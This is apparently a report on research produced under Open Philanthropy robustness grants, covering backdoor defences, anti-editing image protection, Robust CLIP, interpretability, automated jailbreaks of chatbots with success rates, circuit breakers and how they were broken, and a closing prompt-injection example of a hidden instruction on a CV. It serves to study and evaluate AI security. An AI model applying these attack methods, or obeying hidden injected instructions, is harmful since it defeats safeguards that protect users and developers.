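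Datamodel weights estimate this strength, since poisoned images raise one another's margins. The defence searches for groups of images with an unusually strong effect of this kind, removes the 10% of training images that appear most often in such groups, and trains a new model. In the first of eight tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the images, and the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%. Across all eight tests, the defence brought that accuracy to at least 83.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points.

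An earlier defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than the MIT method on pictures with the trigger in six of the eight tests. It did worse in the other two, where the attacker left all the labels correct and made no adversarial changes to the images, and it scored only 71.3% in one of them. The MIT method was more dependable but needed far more computation, because each test required training 100,000 networks.

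One test also exposed a weakness in the central assumption. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and models trained on random halves of the data learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on random 30% selections, but they found the problem by looking at images they knew to be poisoned. A real defender would have to try several selection sizes without knowing which was right.

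The research on hidden triggers is the easiest of the group's work on training data to connect with AI safety. Open Philanthropy made hidden triggers one of its favoured research areas in its 2025 call for proposals, although by then the concern was language models rather than small images in ten categories.

### Photographs that resist editing

In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) used adversarial examples to protect photographs. Before posting a photograph online, its owner adds a change too small to see, which attacks the image generator that someone with bad intentions would rely on to edit it. If someone later edits the photograph with the generator, the result is obviously wrong.

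They tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely available generator. It begins by converting a photograph into a compact list of numbers with a network called an encoder, E. The simpler form of protection looks for the change δ to the photograph x that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z‖², where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

and z is the encoder's output for a plain grey image. To a person the photograph looks the same, but the generator receives something close to a grey rectangle. The search uses projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry's group had used for adversarial training, with 200 steps. A stronger form targets the generator's final picture instead of the encoder's output. Running the gradient through the whole generation process needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte processor has, so the researchers used only a few of its steps.

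For 60 edits, they compared the edited version of the protected photograph with the same edit of the original. The structural similarity between the two, where 1 means identical, was 0.75 with random noise of the same strength, 0.58 with the simpler protection and 0.50 with the stronger protection. In one example, the requested edit was to turn a photograph of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture. The result still included wedding suits under the simpler protection, though with visible flaws, but not under the stronger protection.

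Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might remove its protection, and that the protection might not work on future generators. Both concerns proved justified. In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) found that ordinary JPEG compression weakens such protection. Many websites compress pictures automatically, which could weaken the protection without an attacker doing anything. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that perturbations meant to work on every generator are ineffective on closed commercial editors such as GPT-Image, because outsiders don't know how those systems are built.

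Most attackers can study the current model and try again later, but a protected photograph stays online unchanged while editing models improve, which leaves its owner in a worse position. Salman and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed that developers train each new generator to fail on the protected photographs, in effect planting a backdoor for the public's benefit. The protection would then depend on the developers' cooperation, and a developer willing to cooperate has simpler ways to refuse an edit.

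### Data attribution since 2023

Work on data attribution, which includes datamodels and TRAK, continued after the grant ended. In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used it to choose training text for language models by its estimated effect on the target tasks. On a range of standard tests, the selected text improved results about as much as doubling the computing budget. Selecting text that resembled high-quality writing sometimes did no better than choosing at random.

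In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied a gradient-based method to a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. Like Park and colleagues, they found that text search was still better at finding passages that state a fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that influence the model. This difference shrank as models grew.

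The accuracy problem has also eased. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom, both formerly of Mądry's group, compute how a model's output depends on each training example by following the gradient back through the entire training run. They report nearly optimal predictions of the effect of removing training data. Their method explains a single training run, whereas a datamodel describes the average over many.

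This work could help developers find which training data caused a model's harmful behavior, though none of it makes a model harder to fool. That use is closer to Open Philanthropy's worry about models that learn the wrong thing than most tests with altered pixels were.

### Tsipras and Santurkar at Stanford

The two best-known Stanford papers by Tsipras and Santurkar are further from adversarial robustness, the subject of their grants, than anything the MIT group published. Both papers appeared within the grants' three-year terms.

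Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied how a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any further training. Given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and then the number 4, a person would answer 12. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on longer versions of this puzzle. Each input x was a list of 20 numbers, and the hidden rule multiplied x by a list of weights w that was new every time:

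f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The transformers predicted the next answer about as accurately as least squares, the best standard method for the problem. They also learned more complicated rules, including small decision trees and small neural networks.

The follow-up tests relate to robustness because they gave the trained transformer different kinds of examples from those used in training. It still performed well under many of these changes, which suggests that it had learned a general procedure. The tests involved distribution shift but no attacker, and Open Philanthropy's description of Tsipras's grant does not mention distribution shift.

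*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The comparison used the probability a model gave to each possible answer. Suppose 50% of a group chose "a lot", 30% "some" and 20% "none", and a model gave these answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability a total of 0.55 steps along the scale. Dividing this by the scale's length of two steps and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement of about 0.73.

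By this measure, the models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not eliminate the difference. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left. The models reflected some groups' views poorly, including those of people over 65.

The study has almost nothing to do with adversarial robustness, though it concerns alignment in the broad sense of whose values a model expresses. Tsipras and Santurkar were also among the many co-authors of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models that is closer to the grants' subject because it included tests with typing errors and other small changes to the text.

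Most of this work was off topic if the grants' purpose is read strictly, but Open Philanthropy had chosen people more than projects. Language models became the centre of the field while the grants ran. If the two researchers had kept working on small changes to CIFAR-10 images, their work would have fit the grants' description better but would probably have been less useful.

### The moves to OpenAI and the unspent money

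Mądry joined OpenAI in 2023, while on leave from MIT and before the three-year grant ended. In October of that year, OpenAI announced that he would lead its new Preparedness team, which tests whether models could help cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024, the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. Tsipras and Santurkar had also joined OpenAI by 2024.

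If the aim was to bring capable robustness researchers closer to the safety of advanced systems, Mądry's first post at OpenAI looks like a success, but it is hard to credit to the grant. He was already one of the most prominent people in the field, so OpenAI would have had good reason to recruit him without it. The moves also took three experienced researchers out of universities, where they would have trained students and published more freely.

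It isn't known whether any of the money was left over. Open Philanthropy lists the MIT grant at its full amount, and its page on Tsipras's grant mentions no refund, but this is weak evidence that the universities spent everything, since a funder may not update an old page. Good Ventures did publish the sum that remained when Chaowei Xiao changed universities. The MIT grant could have continued to pay students after Mądry went on leave, but a postdoctoral researcher's grant at Stanford would have been harder to use once that researcher had left.

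## What did the two Tübingen groups produce?

Matthias Hein's group kept working on adversarial robustness during its grant and extended that work from image classifiers to models that handle both images and text. Wieland Brendel, who received almost twice as much money, first helped develop a way to detect weak robustness tests. Brendel then turned to how vision models work internally and why some of them handle unfamiliar images so well.

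The two groups' researchers thank Open Philanthropy in four of six major papers they published between 2022 and 2024. Three of the four are Brendel's, and each names him as the recipient of the money, which makes the link to the 2021 grant unusually clear. The German Research Foundation (DFG) supported all six, so Open Philanthropy was never the only funder.

### Resisting several kinds of attack at once

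Adversarial training protects a network against the kind of attack used in training, and sometimes against little else. Researchers usually limit an attacker on CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values in one of three ways:

- **Largest change:** no value may move by more than 8/255.
- **Total change:** the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most 12.
- **Overall distance:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes may be at most 0.5.

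*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) starts from a network with a robust accuracy of 65.6% under the largest-change limit. Its robust accuracy was only 8.1% under the total-change limit, which lets an attacker alter a few values drastically.

Earlier remedies used all three kinds of attack in training and took two to three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein used only the largest-change and total-change attacks, because for a linear classifier these two also cover overall distance. Suppose the classifier has weights w and a score of s. An attacker can move the score by at most 8/255 × Σ|wᵢ| under the largest-change limit, and by at most 12 × max|wᵢ| under the total-change limit. If neither attacker can flip the answer, both amounts are smaller than s. And since Σwᵢ² is never larger than max|wᵢ| × Σ|wᵢ|,

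√(Σwᵢ²) < s ÷ √(12 × 8/255) ≈ s ÷ 0.61

A change with overall distance d moves the score by at most d × √(Σwᵢ²), so any distance up to 0.61 is safe, more than the required 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, so the result is only a rule of thumb for them, but it held up reasonably well in experiments.

The method, called E-AT, uses one of the two attacks on each batch of images and favours the one that currently does more damage. Three passes through the training images were enough to change the network's behaviour:

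| Limit on the attacker | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 65.6% | 54.3% |
| Overall distance | 66.9% | 78.2% |
| Total change | 8.1% | 58.3% |
| Any of the three | 8.1% | 51.2% |

In gaining broader robustness, the network lost 11 points under the limit it was originally trained for. E-AT also helped somewhat against attacks that were not used in training. A network trained with E-AT classified 15.9% of images correctly under all of eight such attacks, including patches and artificial snow, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained against a single kind of attack.

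The paper came out in May 2021, about three months after the recorded date of Hein's grant, so the grant probably didn't pay for much of the work.

### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

A classifier may recognize hummingbirds partly by the feeders they visit, and ordinary test photographs would rarely reveal this. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful cues of this kind. They counted a cue such as the feeder as harmful only if it could make the classifier answer "hummingbird" for a picture with no hummingbird in it.

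They began by splitting the score for each class into a sum:

score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

Each α is the contribution of one pattern that varies among the class's training images. For hummingbirds, one such pattern was the feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training photographs. A researcher then looked at ten patterns per class, using the five training photographs with the largest α for each pattern and a synthetic picture made by altering a plain grey image to raise α. The synthetic pictures were useful only because the network had undergone adversarial training. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produces meaningless noise.

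The labelling took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful cues remained in 233 classes. An earlier search by other researchers had found 630 spurious cues in 357 classes, but it used looser criteria and missed the hummingbird feeder.

The group also collected 75 real photographs for each of 100 cues, showing the cue without the object. Several classifiers labelled graffiti as "freight car", and bees on a feeder as "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. For each cue, Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave the object's class a higher probability for a photograph of the object than for a photograph of the cue alone. They then averaged the results over the 100 cues, with 1 as a perfect score. ConvNeXt-L, a modern network, scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.910 after first training on a much larger collection.

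These scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the collection includes only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified.

The group's remedy, SpuFix, removes a harmful cue's contribution whenever it is positive, without retraining the network. If a photograph's hummingbird score is 9 and the feeder contributes 4 of that, the corrected score is 5. SpuFix raised the adversarially trained network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. The stronger ConvNeXt-L improved only from 0.910 to 0.913.

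This comes closer than any of Hein's other work to Open Philanthropy's worry about models that learn the wrong rule. But the group thanks the DFG and the Carl Zeiss Foundation for supporting it, and does not mention Open Philanthropy.

### Robust CLIP

Hein's group does thank Open Philanthropy for supporting its work on a defence of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of these models use the image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives a photograph of a dog an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". The developers of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly available models, connected CLIP's image encoder to a language model without retraining the encoder, so anyone who can fool the encoder can fool both systems.

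*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) retrained only the encoder of each system. An earlier method, TeCoA, had used adversarial training with ImageNet's labels, which tied the encoder to ImageNet's classes and damaged its performance on everything else. TeCoA also depends only on an embedding's direction, not its length. If retraining changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), TeCoA registers no change, but the language model receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

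The new method, FARE, needs no labels. For each image x, it minimises

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one and z is an attacked version of the image. In words, even the worst attacked version should get the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. The change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) now costs 3² + 4² = 25. Because clean images keep roughly their old embeddings, the new encoder can replace the old one without further training of the language model.

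Schlarmann and colleagues searched for the worst z with ten steps of projected gradient descent and passed through ImageNet twice, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. They made one version with ε = 2/255 and another with ε = 4/255. The table gives results for LLaVA, with captions scored by their similarity to human ones (higher is better) and answers by their accuracy:

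| Image encoder | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked at 4/255 | Answers, ordinary | Answers, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, ε = 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, ε = 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on ordinary images. Under attack, both lose about half of their performance or more.

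The defence worked much better against attackers who want the model to output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks or a link to a malicious website. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts, even at 2/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either strength. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that such attacks are "no longer possible". That claim is too strong for a defence without a proof. Their attack was demanding, at 10,000 steps, but they tested it on only six sentences, with 25 images for each.

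An attacker may not need access to the target model. Images designed to fool LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's caption score from 79.7 to 8.3, although the two systems use different language models. Replacing their shared encoder with a FARE version stopped these attacks from transferring.

Replacing the encoder also lowered accuracy on images that had not been attacked, from an average of 73.1% to 61.1% on 13 other collections of images and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite pictures. Nor can the new encoder fix the language model's own weaknesses. In a jailbreak test with 40 harmful requests, LLaVA with FARE answered 13 even without an attack on the image. An attack at 16/255 raised that number to 15, compared with a rise from 12 to 24 with the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

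The paper appeared in February 2024, when a three-year grant from February 2021 would have been ending. The group also thanks the DFG, and it thanks the Center for AI Safety for computing resources.

Other researchers have since tried to improve on FARE. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits it with reducing TeCoA's overfitting to the training classes, but describes its lack of text guidance as a limitation and proposes a method that restores that guidance. Hein's AutoAttack was still in use in 2026, through the RobustBench scores that Bunzel cites.

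### Testing the test

Hein's AutoAttack gave researchers a strong standard attack, but a new defence may still happen to block it. Brendel worked on the more general problem of telling whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that alters the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it.

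For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Make random altered copies of the image, most of them well inside the attacker's limit and at least one exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to put the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack. The original image is in the inner class, so every copy at the limit is a known adversarial example.

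An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The researchers also try random changes, because the test is too easy to be informative if those can pass it.

They applied this to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. In the most striking failure, the original attack on a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15% found the planted example only 4% of the time, because a programming error let part of the network change during the attack. With the error corrected and more attack steps, the defence's robust accuracy was at most 1%. Another defence, which tries to detect attacked images, fell from 99% to below 12% once the attack took the detector into account. Nobody had broken either defence before.

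The test caught eleven of the thirteen evaluations, or 85%. This is better read as the share of known weak evaluations that the test catches than as the share of published evaluations that are bad, because other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen defences. In one of the two evaluations the test missed, the attack worked correctly, but the defence's inventors had aimed it at the model's own answer rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find.

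Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation. An attack that fails can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

Of Brendel's papers, this one is closest to the original aims of adversarial robustness research, yet its acknowledgements list German public funders and not Open Philanthropy. Three of its four authors, including Florian Tramèr, did the work at Google. Open Philanthropy had supported Tramèr's doctoral research with its earlier gift to Stanford.

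### Are larger vision models easier to understand?

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of Brendel's work on interpretability. It had funded Brendel to study robustness, a different subject with the same broader aim of making AI safer.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people find larger models easier to understand. There was some reason to hope they would, because larger models make more human-like decisions, and with more units (the small internal detectors that make up a network) they might not have to use one unit for several unrelated things. Paid online workers saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then guessed which of two new photographs activates it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

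The study covered 767 units in nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

When the example pictures were real photographs, people scored about 80% for every network. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Even the 80% overstated how understandable the networks were, because the two photographs in each question were the most extreme in ImageNet. Scores fell sharply with slightly less extreme photographs.

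Other workers saw synthetic images called feature visualizations, which a program creates by adjusting an image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. These helped less than real photographs for every network, and they barely helped on the harder questions. Robustness brought some benefit, since an adversarially trained network produced clearer visualizations than its ordinary counterpart.

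The study tested units one at a time. If a network spreads a concept over many units, people could fail this test even though a different method might explain the network well. The largest network was also small compared with the 22-billion-parameter vision model that others had already built.

### When feature visualizations mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether a feature visualization can misrepresent what a unit does. They applied the worst-case thinking of adversarial robustness to this tool for understanding models. They built a small circuit designed to hide part of a model's behaviour from an inspector who relies on these pictures, as a company might want to do.

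The circuit takes one unit F that responds to feathers, another unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a detector E that outputs 1 for a real photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. With k a large constant, the new unit's activation is

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

One of the groups built a network unit that detects feathers in real photographs but doughnuts in synthetic pictures. Because a unit's visualization is a synthetic picture generated to activate it, this unit's visualization shows a doughnut. The group did this to the whole last layer of a network and could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

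Such sabotage may be rare, so they also examined an unmodified network. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and higher only in the last third.

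Better visualizations of this type can't fully solve the problem, because they show where a unit's activation is highest, which reveals little about its activation elsewhere. For x between 0 and 1, for example, the functions x and x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 their values are 0.9 and about 0.00003. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points doesn't guarantee any useful prediction of the activation elsewhere. Visualizations may still be informative in many cases, and the researchers recommend using them to form hypotheses and then checking those hypotheses by other means.

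Hein's group had used much the same procedure to search for spurious cues. Its synthetic images suggested that the classifier relied on bird feeders, and photographs of real feeders confirmed this.

Geirhos and one of the two senior authors worked at Google DeepMind, so Open Philanthropy can have funded only part of this research.

### Did CLIP see the test in advance?

CLIP is unusually good at recognizing sketches and other pictures that differ from ordinary photographs. This could be because it is robust to distribution shift, or because the hundreds of millions of internet images it learned from include many that resemble the test pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found good reason to suspect the second explanation. LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions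 of CLIP, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in a standard test of sketches, while ImageNet's training images contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with near-duplicates and 35% on those with no close match.

To measure the effect, they retrained CLIP without the images that most resembled the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every picture in a reduced version of LAION that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the new training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is.

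Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage. The remaining 30 points or so must come from something else in the larger collection, perhaps its variety.

The result does not show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP may have learned what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this question open. They did not try to remove all sketches, because it is hard to define what counts as one. A tattoo might, for example.

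Matthias Bethge, who also received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2023, was a co-author, but the acknowledgement lists Brendel as the grant's recipient. By then, according to his group's page for *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Brendel had left the university for the Max Planck Institute and had also become a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2023. The grant apparently continued to support his research after he moved.

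## What did the Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley professors produce?

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and David Wagner and Dawn Song of Berkeley were known for research on image classifiers when Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 for each. By early 2024 all three had moved to language models. Kolter co-wrote an automatic attack on chatbots' safety training and later a defence against such attacks. Wagner's group trained models to resist prompt injection, and Song helped write one of the first broad tests of commercial models. Of these papers, only Wagner's are known to acknowledge Open Philanthropy.

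### A guarantee from ready-made parts

In 2022 Kolter was still working on images. Randomized smoothing, the certified defence he had helped refine, classifies many noisy copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. It needs a classifier that works on very noisy images, but training a classifier to do this makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs. In 2020 Kolter and others had tried to avoid this problem by cleaning the noisy copies with a specially trained network, but they could certify only 33% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

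Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much further without training anything. Kolter was one of the six authors. They cleaned the copies with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the photograph.
2. Run the diffusion model once to remove the noise.
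3. Give the cleaned photograph to an ordinary classifier.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the most common answer.

The guarantee from randomized smoothing still holds, because its proof allows any classifier, including one that cleans the picture first. The only adjustment is to match the two kinds of noise. Smoothing produces x + σ·noise, while a diffusion model expects √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where α gets smaller as the noise gets stronger. Multiplying the smoothed picture by √α gives the right form if

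σ² = (1 − α) / α

For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The photograph is then multiplied by 0.894, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.447, which is half of 0.894, as required.

Image generators normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. A single large step gives a blurrier picture, but the classifier recognized it more often because small steps tend to add details that were not in the original.

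| Share of ImageNet photographs certified at radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter's 2019 method | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier result | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| With the diffusion model | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The gain is large at small radii and disappears at larger ones. Carlini and colleagues write that their method beats specially trained models on ImageNet up to a radius of 2, but in their results an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. They suspect that the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is very strong.

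Some of the gain also comes from extra training data. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7% when they replaced their classifier with one trained only on CIFAR-10. The method needs a lot of computation, too. The two ImageNet networks together have 857 million parameters, and each has to run 10,000 times to certify one photograph.

Other researchers built on the idea. In *DiffSmooth* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues certified 53% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.5. One of the colleagues, Chaowei Xiao, had received a robustness grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Cleaned photographs still differ somewhat from the ones that classifiers learn from, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct for this.

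### An automatic attack on chatbots

People found early jailbreaks by trying one phrasing after another. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a computer could do the searching. Kolter was again a co-author, as was Nicholas Carlini. The program looked for a short piece of text that would make a model comply when added to a harmful request. The researchers built these texts using small open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see.

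Jailbreaks have a simpler threat model than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has to keep the change small, since a large one could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because no added text should make a model help with a serious crime.

On Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a single text worked for 84% of 100 harmful requests that had played no part in the search. The researchers also tested the commercial models with 388 requests:

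| Model | Complied with the plain request | Complied with at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

These rates count an attack as successful if any one of several texts works. The best single text succeeded 34.5% of the time on GPT-4. PaLM 2's rate is less comparable because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

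The attack may have carried over so well to OpenAI's models because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the lower success rates against other companies' models are weaker evidence of how safe those models were. Zou and colleagues also thought that a separate filter might have protected Claude.

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publication and expected the companies to block the particular texts. Blocking them would not fix the underlying weakness, and the researchers did not know whether anyone could fix it. They also noted that the best defences for image classifiers, including Kolter's own work on randomized smoothing, are almost never used in practice because they need too much computing, reduce accuracy and cover only narrow kinds of attack.

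In 2025, Schmidt Sciences funded Kolter to study why an attack built on one model works on another, which researchers still do not fully understand. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the $10 million programme supports 27 projects. An equal share would be about $370,000, close to Kolter's Open Philanthropy grant. Kolter has joined the board of OpenAI, whose models were among those the 2023 attack worked on best.

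### DecodingTrust

A month before the attack appeared, Song and many co-authors, including Dan Hendrycks, released *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Five of its eight measures cover toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The other three cover robustness to adversarial inputs, to data unlike the training data, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The grant's subject was therefore only part of the study.

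GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy of the two models on standard tests, but it was more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may follow instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

This seems to conflict with Kolter's results, in which the automatic attack worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, but the two studies used different attacks. Text from an automatic search can look like gibberish and exploits quirks that models happen to share, so it may fail on a model without them. A jailbreak in plain language depends on the model's ability to understand and follow it, so a more capable model could be more vulnerable.

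*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of research at a workshop on trustworthy language technology, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. The models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now long out of date, so its main lasting contribution is its method of testing many kinds of failure together.

Song has since worked on prompt injection, co-writing a 2025 method for detecting it and a critical evaluation of defences published in 2026.

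### Circuit breakers

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the model's ability to write such answers. Most of the work took place at Gray Swan AI, a company Kolter advised.

Their method changes the activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. It uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary conversations, and compares the model in training with an unchanged copy of the original. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a text and h the new model's. Training minimises

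- max(0, cos(h₀, h)) for harmful texts
- ‖h₀ − h‖ for ordinary texts

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At first only the term for the harmful texts counts, then the weight shifts gradually until both terms count equally.

Suppose the original activations on a harmful text are (3, 4). If the new ones are (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so the model has barely changed. If they are (4, −3), the cosine similarity is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and training has nothing left to correct. The rest of the network no longer receives the signal it used to write the harmful answer, so the output typically breaks down. On an ordinary text, the penalty for the same change would be √(1² + 7²) ≈ 7.1, so training keeps those activations close to their original values.

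The developer only has to supply examples of harmful output, not foresee how an attacker might obtain it. The table compares the results with those of adversarial training on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The average covers nine attacks and one test without an attack.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Average compliance with harmful requests | Compliance under the 2023 automatic attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
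|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | 88.7% | 7.60 |
| Adversarial training | 31.7% | 7.8% | 6.00 |
| Circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 7.53 |

Adversarial training used the 2023 attack, and the resulting model resisted that attack slightly better than the model with circuit breakers. But it did much worse against most of the other attacks and lost more of its general ability. On Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, but they also raised the refusal rate for everyday requests from 2.2% to 6.2%.

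The method also worked on a model that accepts pictures. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 32/255, compliance with harmful requests fell by 84%. This does not solve the older problem of adversarial attacks on image classifiers, because mislabeling a cat produces no harmful output for the circuit breakers to detect. Zou and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not long conversations.

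The strongest claims did not last long. In one of the original tests, the attacker could change the numbers that represent the input text inside the model, and the reported success rates were 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that with a few simple improvements, this kind of attack succeeded every time.

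Zou and colleagues had called this threat model unrealistically strong, and users of a commercial chatbot do lack the access it assumes. But anyone who downloads an open model has that access, so circuit breakers offer open models little protection against a skilled attacker.

### Separating instructions from data

Jailbreaks come from a model's user. In prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a job applicant might write an instruction in tiny print on a CV for the model to give the CV the top score.

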